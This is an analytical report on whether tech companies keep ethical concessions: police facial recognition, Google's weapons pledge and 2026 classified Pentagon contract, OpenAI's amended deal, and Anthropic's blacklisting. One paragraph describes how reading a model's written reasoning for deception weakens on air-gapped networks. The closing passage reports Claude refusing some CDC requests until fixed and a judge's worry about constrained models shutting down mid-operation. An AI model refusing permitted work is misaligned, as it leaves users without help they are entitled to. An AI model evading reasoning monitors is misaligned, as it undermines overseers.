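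In June 2024 Amazon still maintained that it was keeping its word on police use of Rekognition. Charles Forrest, a former employee, disputes this in a British lawsuit, alleging that Amazon sold the service to UK law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

The promise does not cover military use. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military unit uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for analysis with Rekognition in early 2024, according to a second-hand summary in Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. According to the summary, Amazon's cloud division said it could not see what its customers were running. If so, Amazon can't easily know whether police customers are respecting the halt.

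Microsoft's halt has lasted best. In June 2020 the company said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until strong regulation existed. As of June 2026, the terms for its Face service still forbade use by or for state and local police in the United States, and Microsoft makes every new customer agree to this. Worldwide, it also bans police from running live facial recognition on body cameras and dashboard cameras to identify people in public. It allows some official uses, such as identifying an adult suspect already under arrest or responding to a life-threatening emergency. In May 2024 it added the ban on facial recognition for US police to its terms for OpenAI's models on its cloud, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*.

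The wording of Microsoft's promise probably helped its ban last. Amazon's halt had an end date, so managers had to decide whether to renew it. Microsoft's ends only when the government regulates. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes federal limits on biometric surveillance that were still only a bill when lawmakers proposed them again in September 2026. Microsoft can therefore keep its ban without making a new decision. However, a term that customers accept with a click is only an announced change in what police do, and none of the three halts prevents a police department from buying from someone else.

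### How often companies respond at all

Most complaints about AI begin with a news story about something that went wrong, and few come with a benchmark and a second test. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects these stories. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analyzed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, along with their 4,743 reports. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a public response from whoever built or ran the system. They had tagged 163 reports from 48 incidents, or 5% of the incidents.

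Even that overstates how often developers answered. When Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports, 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded what victims, parents or legislators had done. Others quoted a spokesperson who had been pressed for comment by a journalist and often blamed a supplier or the user. Only five were official statements that the company had volunteered. The paper gives this as 5 of 64 reports in one passage and 5 of 163 in another. The larger total must be right, since 5 of 163 is 3%, which matches the 97% that fell short. At most five of 962 incidents, about half a percent, therefore led to a proper public response in the archive.

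Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Google issued a statement after its Gemini chatbot generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Both companies said they would learn from what had happened but did not say what they would do differently.

Being identifiable did little to make companies respond. In 71.5% of incidents, news reports made clear who had built the system and who was running it. Incidents in which one company had done both made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a tagged response. This comparison is rough because many of the tags recorded other people's reactions. The few substantial responses tended to follow outside compulsion. Detroit's police, for example, changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

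A larger study seems to show the opposite. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to list what anyone had done in response. The model found no response for 2,803 entries. They classified 6,893 of the rest, or 71% of the total, compared with 5% in the other study.

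Most of the difference comes from what was counted. Popchanovska and colleagues counted any lawsuit, police inquiry, regulator's order or company promise, no matter who took the step. Courts, police or regulators acted in 34% to 45% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Someone restricted or withdrew a system in 20% to 25%, and these cases come closest to a fix.

The researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the reported actions. One entry rests on a newspaper article headlined "YouTube Kids app is STILL showing disturbing videos". The model extracted nine responses by YouTube from it, including an apology and the removal of the disturbing content. In a test of the extraction, 86.7% of the listed actions were faithful to their source articles. Most of the errors came from dropping an attribution or a hedge, which can turn a company's claim to have done something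 into a record that it did.

Both studies also depend on what journalists choose to cover, because a harm enters these databases only if a reporter thinks it worth a story, and reporters prefer what is surprising or controversial. The AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language news, and a handful of its editors submit a large share of the reports. Since companies respond more often to scandals than to dull faults, the response rate may well be higher among recorded incidents than among all incidents. News coverage can also make the recorded rate too low, because a company that quietly retrains a model gives reporters nothing to write about. Companies that ignore complaints rarely make news for it either, which may be why outright denial appears in only 3% to 4% of the classified entries. Some events also appear in more than one of the three databases, and Popchanovska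 and colleagues counted them each time.

Using a single article per incident can also leave out later fixes, because the article is the first one linked to the entry and may predate them. If Gender Shades had entered the data through the *New York Times* story of February 2018, the record would not have included the new versions that Microsoft and Face++ released that June.

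## Do concessions last? Google and military work, 2018 to 2026

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and the promise stayed on its website for almost seven years. It is a better test of whether concessions last than the halts on selling facial recognition to police, because Google's employees won it publicly, the company put it in writing, and its later contracts show what it went on to sell.

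### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Google's part was worth a few million dollars. In the spring of 2018, employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. The petition had about 3,000 names when the press first reported it and eventually about 4,000. Accounts differ on how many employees resigned. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens left, while The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* puts the number at 12 or more.

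Google conceded within about two months. It confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The principles ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", along with surveillance that violates international norms.

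The petitioners got their narrow demand in full when the contract ran out in March 2019, which anyone could check. They got only part of their broad demand. According to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over Google's work on the drone program, and Maven has since become a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

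That autumn Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner attributes the withdrawal to the new principles. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit them, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

### What the pledge left open

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centers in Israel and supply cloud services to Israeli public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids the companies from shutting off their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google says Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive military work related to weapons or intelligence, but training materials leaked in 2022 indicated that Israeli ministries, including the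 defense ministry, could use all of Google Cloud's AI tools, such as face detection and object tracking. These claims can both be true, because a contract that isn't aimed at military work can still give a military customer access to the tools.

In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Neither deal clearly broke the pledge, because the principal purpose of cloud storage, or of a general tool for recognizing objects, is not to injure people. The pledge was worded for a company that might be asked to build weapons, but Google was selling general tools to customers that already had them.

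Google deleted the pledge on February 4, 2025, and gave its explanation in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership," that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that supports national security. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points out that the post did not mention the deleted promises.

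Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying that Google had always weighed benefits against harms and required the benefits to be substantially greater. Turner replies that a principle is something a company commits to in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later. Turner's argument is stronger, because the 2018 document had a section listing applications that Google would not pursue, whatever the benefits, and Google has since removed that section.

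It is harder to say whether the deletion changed what Google sold. The old wording might well have allowed the classified contract Google signed in 2026, since Gemini is a general-purpose AI model, not a weapon. The ban on surveillance would have been harder to reconcile with the contract. Even so, employees would have had a written promise to quote, and Google would have had to explain publicly how the contract complied with it.

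### The 2026 letter

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that runs on Gemini. In March 2026 Google added AI agents for the department's three million personnel, including ready-made ones for tasks such as summarizing meetings and building budgets. All of this was unclassified. Pentagon official Emil Michael told Bloomberg that classified and top-secret work would come next, according to The Next Web.

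By then the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until July 8 to accept contracts allowing any lawful use, and it had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing. Turner spent about two months trying to stop Google from agreeing. He organized a petition from about 250 colleagues to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules with advice from experts in military law. The draft would have required human control over each use of force, barred AI profiling of people who were not already under investigation, and set up a review body that reported to the chief scientist. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft, but Turner never received their assessment. This account is Turner's alone, and he leaves out most of what people told him privately, so readers can't check how managers saw it.

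On April 27, more than 580 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. The signers included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. About a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

The demand was sweeping because classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or to Google's own systems. Google can't see what soldiers ask the model or what they do with its answers, so it could not detect a breach of any limit it negotiated. The signers concluded that the only sure way to avoid harmful uses was to stay off those networks.

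The letter may have arrived too late to matter. Google amended its contract that same Monday, according to Tom's Hardware, and confirmed the deal on Tuesday. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) describes the amendment as extending an existing $200 million agreement. Hundreds more employees signed the letter in the following days, but Google kept the contract.

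### What the contract binds

Google has not published the contract, so outsiders know it from leaks and press reports. Four of its terms matter most.

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the AI for "any lawful government purpose". | The Pentagon has to obey the law, as it did already. |
| The AI is not meant to be used, and "should not" be used, for mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight. | Experts think it puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. |
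| Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. | Google can't object to a particular use. |
| Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. | Google has to act, even if its own safeguards are what is in the way. |

The firm obligations fall on Google. "Should not" expresses an expectation, and the contract does not define "appropriate". The words about human oversight could apply to both surveillance and weapons, in which case mass surveillance with a person in charge would meet even that expectation.

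Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that these terms let the government do anything lawful and require Google to remove any safeguard that stands in the way. He thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract and that the rest may undercut those assurances.

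No US statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive asks for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. *Google’s Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight, but the contract gives Google no way to enforce this position.

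The air gap also weakens Google's own safety checks. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is deceiving its users. Turner argues that Google's plans for catching a dangerous model depend heavily on this monitoring. On a classified network, the military would have to train people to do it, and the reported terms don't require that.

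### Why the second protest failed

Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, attributed the staff's loss of influence to layoffs and the closing of internal forums. Both probably help explain why fewer people signed, but they explain less well why managers ignored those who did. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry about people leaving. Belfield's argument that scarce researchers have bargaining power should apply to DeepMind's researchers more than to almost anyone. Steinhorn's main sources are union supporters, who have reason to stress their own strength, but few people in the industry would dispute that such researchers are hard to replace.

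The change on the government's side looks more important. When Google gave up a small contract in 2018, it risked annoying a customer. By 2026 it had seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep military contractors away from a company's products. A judge blocked the label, but the Pentagon had already made the threat. Turner had warned colleagues beforehand that Google would probably give in, pointing to its many government contracts and its antitrust cases. Refusing would have put much more at risk than the contract. Pichai was promoting a $240 billion backlog at about the time of the deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The $200 million agreement is less than 0.1% of that.

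Fear can't be the whole explanation, though. Google took the Pentagon cloud work in 2022 and deleted its pledge a year before the Pentagon turned against Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who used to work at Google, speculated in 2025 that the company had dropped the pledge because it feared the new administration would treat it badly, but he said he had no inside information. Fear also doesn't explain the terms well, since OpenAI was dealing with the same Pentagon and apparently got better ones.

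Managers could answer the letter by pointing to competition. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, so a refusal would not have kept AI off classified networks. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have since accepted similar terms. The Pentagon's AI chief said that avoiding dependence on any one supplier was a priority, and having several suppliers makes each one easier to replace. But this argument was weaker in April than in May. If Google had refused alongside Anthropic, two of the leading developers would have been holding out, and the others might have found it easier to ask for limits.

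The 2018 victory may have made the second protest harder to win. In March 2026 *The New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and they worried it might back out again. A court brief supporting Anthropic, signed by Dean and other Google researchers, added to their worry. A company trying to overcome that reputation has a reason to accept terms that leave it little room to change its mind. The terms Google accepted are consistent with that motive, though I know of no evidence that its negotiators thought this way.

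Turner had expected a mass protest to fail. He thought losing a hundred ordinary engineers would not sway Google, but losing a few of its stars might, and that losing Dean alone might be enough. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean did not threaten to leave, but doesn't know what Dean said to Pichai. His theory that a few irreplaceable people hold most of the leverage therefore remains untested.

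### Staff turn to the law

Several employees have left over the military work, including Turner and the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles.

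Liguori's contract had a lifetime non-disparagement clause, which she broke to speak to the press. In early November, Breese reports, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. Liguori won this concession by leaving, but it was not what she had wanted. So far Google has only announced the change, which affects what former employees may say about the military contracts but leaves the contracts in place.

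Employees who stayed are seeking leverage that doesn't depend on managers' goodwill. On November 12 two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support at DeepMind to trigger a ballot. About 1,000 staff would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

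The organizers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that would let an army kill civilians indiscriminately. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's lawyers argue that the union could bargain only over matters such as holidays and hours. They have a strong case, because the British procedure for compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. A union that won the ballot could still press for more, and it could organize a strike more easily than the signers of an open letter. But Google would not have to negotiate about weapons.

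### The drone contest that Google left

Some of Google's conduct in 2026 points the other way. The Pentagon was running a $100 million prize contest for technology that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left," into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. Google's entry advanced, but on February 11 the company told the government that it was pulling out.

Google said it withdrew because of a lack of "resourcing," but Bloomberg, which saw internal records, reported that the decision followed an ethics review. No public protest had targeted the contest, and the withdrawal became known only on the day Google confirmed its classified deal. If Google had withdrawn to improve its image, it would probably have publicized the decision.

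Google's ethics review seems to be a 2018 concession that outlasted the pledge. McDonnell, King and Soule found that the committees companies set up under pressure tend to last. The review is also more than symbolic, since it can stop a $100 million bid. Turner, who is largely critical of Google's governance, concedes that it had real power.

However, reviewers can only judge the proposals they see. The drone contest had a stated purpose they could object to. Under the classified contract, the Pentagon need not tell Google what it is doing with Gemini, so reviewers may never have a proposal to reject. Google also withdrew about two weeks before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, so the withdrawal shows that Google would turn down weapons work in early February, but not whether it would do so now.

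### Protests at Microsoft and over Nimbus

In February 2019, Microsoft employees made a demand like the Maven petition, asking the company to cancel a $479 million Army contract for headsets based on its HoloLens, which overlays digital images on the wearer's view. Within days the chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. In 2021 the Army agreed to a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion. The headset then ran into technical trouble, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the program to Anduril, a weapons company, for reasons unrelated to the protest.

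Google took a harder line over Nimbus than it had over Maven. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 people the next day and more the following week, about 50 in total by the organizers' count. The company said it fired them for disrupting work. Signing a petition, as employees did over Maven, is less disruptive than occupying an office, so the two responses are not strictly comparable. But employees deciding whether to sign the 2026 letter would have remembered the firings.

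Staff and outside critics had more success with Microsoft in 2025. In August *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Protesters occupied parts of Microsoft's headquarters, and the company fired several employees who took part. It also commissioned an outside review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and that Microsoft had cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

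This was a narrow concession. Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts, and the unit had reportedly already begun moving its data elsewhere. But Microsoft acted against a military customer during a war, which Google has not done. It seems to have acted because journalists had described one specific use in enough detail for reviewers to check, and because its standard terms forbade the mass surveillance of civilians. Google could not easily have done the same, because the Nimbus contract bars it from denying service to particular government bodies.

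Critics of military contracts tend to focus on whether a company signs, but these cases suggest they should also ask whether it can get out. Google left Maven by not renewing the contract, and Microsoft could point to a rule that its customer had broken. Google can do neither while the contracts it signed in 2021 and 2026 are in force.

### What the 2018 concession cost

The pledge against weapons lasted six years and eight months, a long time for a corporate promise, and it cost Google very little. Google gave up a few million dollars on Maven. Palantir's $13 billion is a poor measure of Google's loss, because nobody in 2018 knew that the program would grow so large, and Google might not have kept the work. The Pentagon canceled the $10 billion cloud contract in 2021 before anyone had earned much from it, and Google won a share of the contract that replaced it.

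For most of the time Google's pledge was in force, it forbade things that few customers were asking the company to do, so Google gave up little by keeping it. Google withdrew the pledge when military AI had become valuable and refusing the Pentagon had become risky. That should make people cautious about promises that a company has never had to give anything up to keep.

The protest probably kept Google out of Maven, so its engineers did not spend those years improving software that helps the military find targets. The officials who hesitated over Google in 2026 evidently believed that its staff could still make it withdraw. But for people under the drones, the protest made little difference that anyone has been able to measure, since Palantir was doing the work from 2019.

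## Do customers have leverage? OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the ChatGPT boycott

Google's managers signed their 2026 Pentagon contract despite staff objections. OpenAI had signed one two months earlier, which angered customers as well as employees. People began deleting ChatGPT the day after OpenAI signed, and by the third day the company had announced new contract wording. The boycott alone may not explain this change, because users were only one of several groups pressing OpenAI, and the dispute had started months before with a different developer.

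### Why the Pentagon cut off Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how these terms led to a dispute. Judge Rita Lin had the emails between the two sides when she wrote it.

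In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own.

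The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, also objected to how exceptions would work. He said Anthropic's leaders had told a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission. A commander would understandably not want to make that call in the middle of an operation.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. On Friday, February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's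 products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

OpenAI announced its own contract for classified networks within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had voiced support for Anthropic's position earlier that week (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Altman conceded that the deal was rushed but said he wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the industry. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

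### What the boycott numbers measure

The most quoted number comes from Sensor Tower (2026), a company that estimates how people use apps. It estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, February 28, to almost four times Friday's level. We can't tell from this percentage how many people deleted the app. The jump was unusual, though, because the daily change had averaged 9% over the previous month. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls ran at about three times their usual daily rate.

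Four days of uninstalls at triple the usual rate add about eight ordinary days' worth. *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*, an article on the marketing site ContentGrip, reports that ChatGPT has 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide. The extra uninstalls would equal 1% of those users only if more than 300,000 Americans deleted the app on an ordinary day. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

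Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that Saturday. It was still first among free iPhone apps a week later, according to The American Bazaar. Download charts count new installations, so they favor an app that most people don't have yet, and someone who installed Claude but kept ChatGPT would still have raised Claude's ranking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% on the Saturday. That is a good sign of anger, but leaving a review takes little effort.

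QuitGPT, the campaign urging people to leave ChatGPT, claimed 1.5 million participants and later 2.5 million. Such a count can't show how many people canceled a subscription and how many only clicked. King found that people who thought they had joined a boycott bought no less than anyone else, which is a reason to treat these totals as a measure of opinion rather than behavior.

### What OpenAI changed

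OpenAI published parts of its contract on February 28 and new wording on March 2 in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | First published wording | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Overall permission | The Pentagon may use the AI for "all lawful purposes". | No change |
| Watching Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as existing law defines the limits | The AI "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of them. |
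| Data bought from brokers | No mention | The ban covers "commercially acquired" personal information. |
| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence work must comply with listed laws and have a defined foreign purpose. | OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use the service without a new agreement. |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI will not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. | No change |

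The change on purchased data is the best evidence that the outcry achieved something specific. The first version protected only "private information", which, according to Axios' *Scoop*, would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial details that brokers sell. Over the weekend Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said in reply to questions on X that the company couldn't protect against an agency buying such data. Two days later OpenAI had wording that forbids using its AI to track Americans with the data, though it still can't stop the purchase.

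The new wording has weak points. The word "intentionally" leaves room for information about Americans that the military collects while watching someone else, which US surveillance law has long treated as incidental. The ban also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a court might read it as adding nothing to existing law. The quoted contract text doesn't include the exclusion of intelligence agencies. According to Beatrice Nolan, Mulligan named the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that analyzes satellite images as excluded, but OpenAI and the Pentagon could add them through a further contract modification, and nothing in the published terms requires them to announce it.

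The amendment did nothing about weapons. OpenAI argues that later changes in law or policy can't loosen its contract, because the contract refers to current laws and policies. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who criticized Google's terms, thought this was probably right about surveillance law. But the Pentagon can change its weapons policy whenever it likes, and Bullock saw nothing in the published wording that would hold it to the current policy.

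OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, and its contract covers only models on cloud servers. This would rule out a drone with an OpenAI model on board. The cloud-only limit is less reassuring about a model in a data center that picks targets for weapons elsewhere. In that case, the safeguard would be OpenAI's filters and staff. Leo Gao, an OpenAI safety researcher, called the restrictions in the contract's first version "window dressing".

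Altman asked Michael for the changes. By Monday night the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it, according to Axios. OpenAI's page describes the wording as part of the agreement. The company says government rules stop it from publishing a classified contract in full, so outsiders can't check the announced amendment against a signed copy.

### Who can check compliance

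OpenAI's best argument against Anthropic's approach is that writing down a limit doesn't enforce it. OpenAI runs its models on cloud servers, with filters that can refuse a request, and it says engineers with security clearances will work alongside the military. Lin's findings support this criticism. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The military version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the system couldn't block anything. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, it has a much better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had.

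But then OpenAI would have to act on it. It says it could terminate the contract, which would mean confronting a customer that had just punished a rival for saying no. One of Michael's complaints in the memo justifying the label was that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. In court he explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. An OpenAI engineer who suspects a breach now knows that even asking about it can count against a supplier.

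Nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can independently check the deal. According to Beatrice Nolan, some OpenAI employees and independent analysts proposed that outside lawyers read the whole contract and report to concerned staff. That review would have shown staff what the contract permits, but not how the military uses the models. The Pentagon also plans a working group with AI labs and cloud providers, which OpenAI describes as a forum for dialogue. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled messages that week only raised more questions about how far it would go for the government.

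Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the new wording but wrote that people's safety shouldn't depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned in the same article that secrecy would make it hard to learn what military AI does to civilians in war.

### Users, staff and Anthropic's example

All the pressure came within about three days, so nobody can say exactly how much each group contributed. The QuitGPT protest outside OpenAI's offices can be ruled out as a cause, though, because it took place on Tuesday, March 3, the day after the company announced the amendment.

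By then, OpenAI could presumably see from its own uninstall figures that users were angry. But managers could not have worked out from those figures that they should add a clause about data brokers.

The staff's complaints were more specific. Many OpenAI employees had already signed a letter backing Anthropic's refusal, and Townhall, a conservative site, reported almost 500 signers from OpenAI and Google combined. Several OpenAI employees criticized the contract publicly. In a message to employees that he then shared on X, Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy." Brown said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language left open some new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. Managers who worry about losing researchers have good reason to listen to complaints like these.

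Anthropic had raised the problem of purchased data first. According to *The Atlantic*, the issue was one of the main reasons the company's talks with the Pentagon broke down. When OpenAI announced a deal with supposedly stronger safeguards, critics could compare it with the terms Anthropic had refused to sign. Anthropic also gave angry users another chatbot to switch to, much as Bud Light drinkers could easily switch to another light beer.

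The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree. It had just lost a supplier and wanted the replacement deal to last. An official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon had no plans to spy on Americans, as it maintained, the new clause barely restricted it. The Pentagon also kept the phrase "all lawful purposes", which critics had opposed.

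The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's example and OpenAI's staff determined what changed, while the loss of users made the company act faster. Staff pressure alone seems not to have been enough at Google, which accepted weaker terms in April, although Google had also seen what happened to Anthropic before it signed. None of this pressure got OpenAI to leave the contract, and within days the company was reportedly considering another one, for NATO's unclassified networks.

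### Whether the boycott left a mark

Sensor Tower's uninstall figures stop on March 3, when the daily number was still rising. Outsiders don't have the monthly counts of paying subscribers needed to tell whether those users came back. The evidence from the following weeks is indirect.

By late March, OpenAI had raised another $10 billion, bringing its funding round to more than $120 billion, and it planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*. Its investors probably did not expect a lasting loss of customers. But at least one senior employee left over the contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware for OpenAI's robotics work, wrote that domestic surveillance and autonomous killing were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

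Transformer's writer thought Anthropic was by then winning both commercially and in public opinion. But its coding tool, Claude Code, had been growing quickly since late 2025, before the Pentagon dispute. Any figures showing Claude gaining on ChatGPT through 2026 would therefore not distinguish customers who preferred Claude from those who disliked OpenAI's contract.

OpenAI also worked on its image in ways unrelated to the military. In late March its nonprofit foundation announced at least $1 billion in grants for the year, for work such as Alzheimer's research. OpenAI had promised the money earlier, and Transformer called the timing fortuitous for a company trying to regain the moral high ground. McDonnell and King similarly found that boycotted firms put out more news of their good works, without mentioning the boycott. The same week as the grant announcement, OpenAI shelved plans for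 erotic content in ChatGPT after staff and investors raised concerns.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws to label it. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of the case on August 27.

The law at issue in the case before Lin defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael's four-page memo had warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during combat. By August the government had largely dropped this argument. It did not dispute that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

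The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, mostly because of things the company had said in public. In the memo, it complained of an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for constitutionally protected speech. The ruling struck down the label under that law, the ban across federal agencies and the order to military contractors, but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from someone else.

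Anthropic's label under the other law remained in effect, and Michael posted after the ruling that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to exclude a supplier that refused the Pentagon's terms, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

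This worry has some basis. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. But the limits in dispute were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon signed OpenAI's contract even though Katsas's objection seems to apply more to it than to Anthropic's, because OpenAI's includes filters that can refuse a request.

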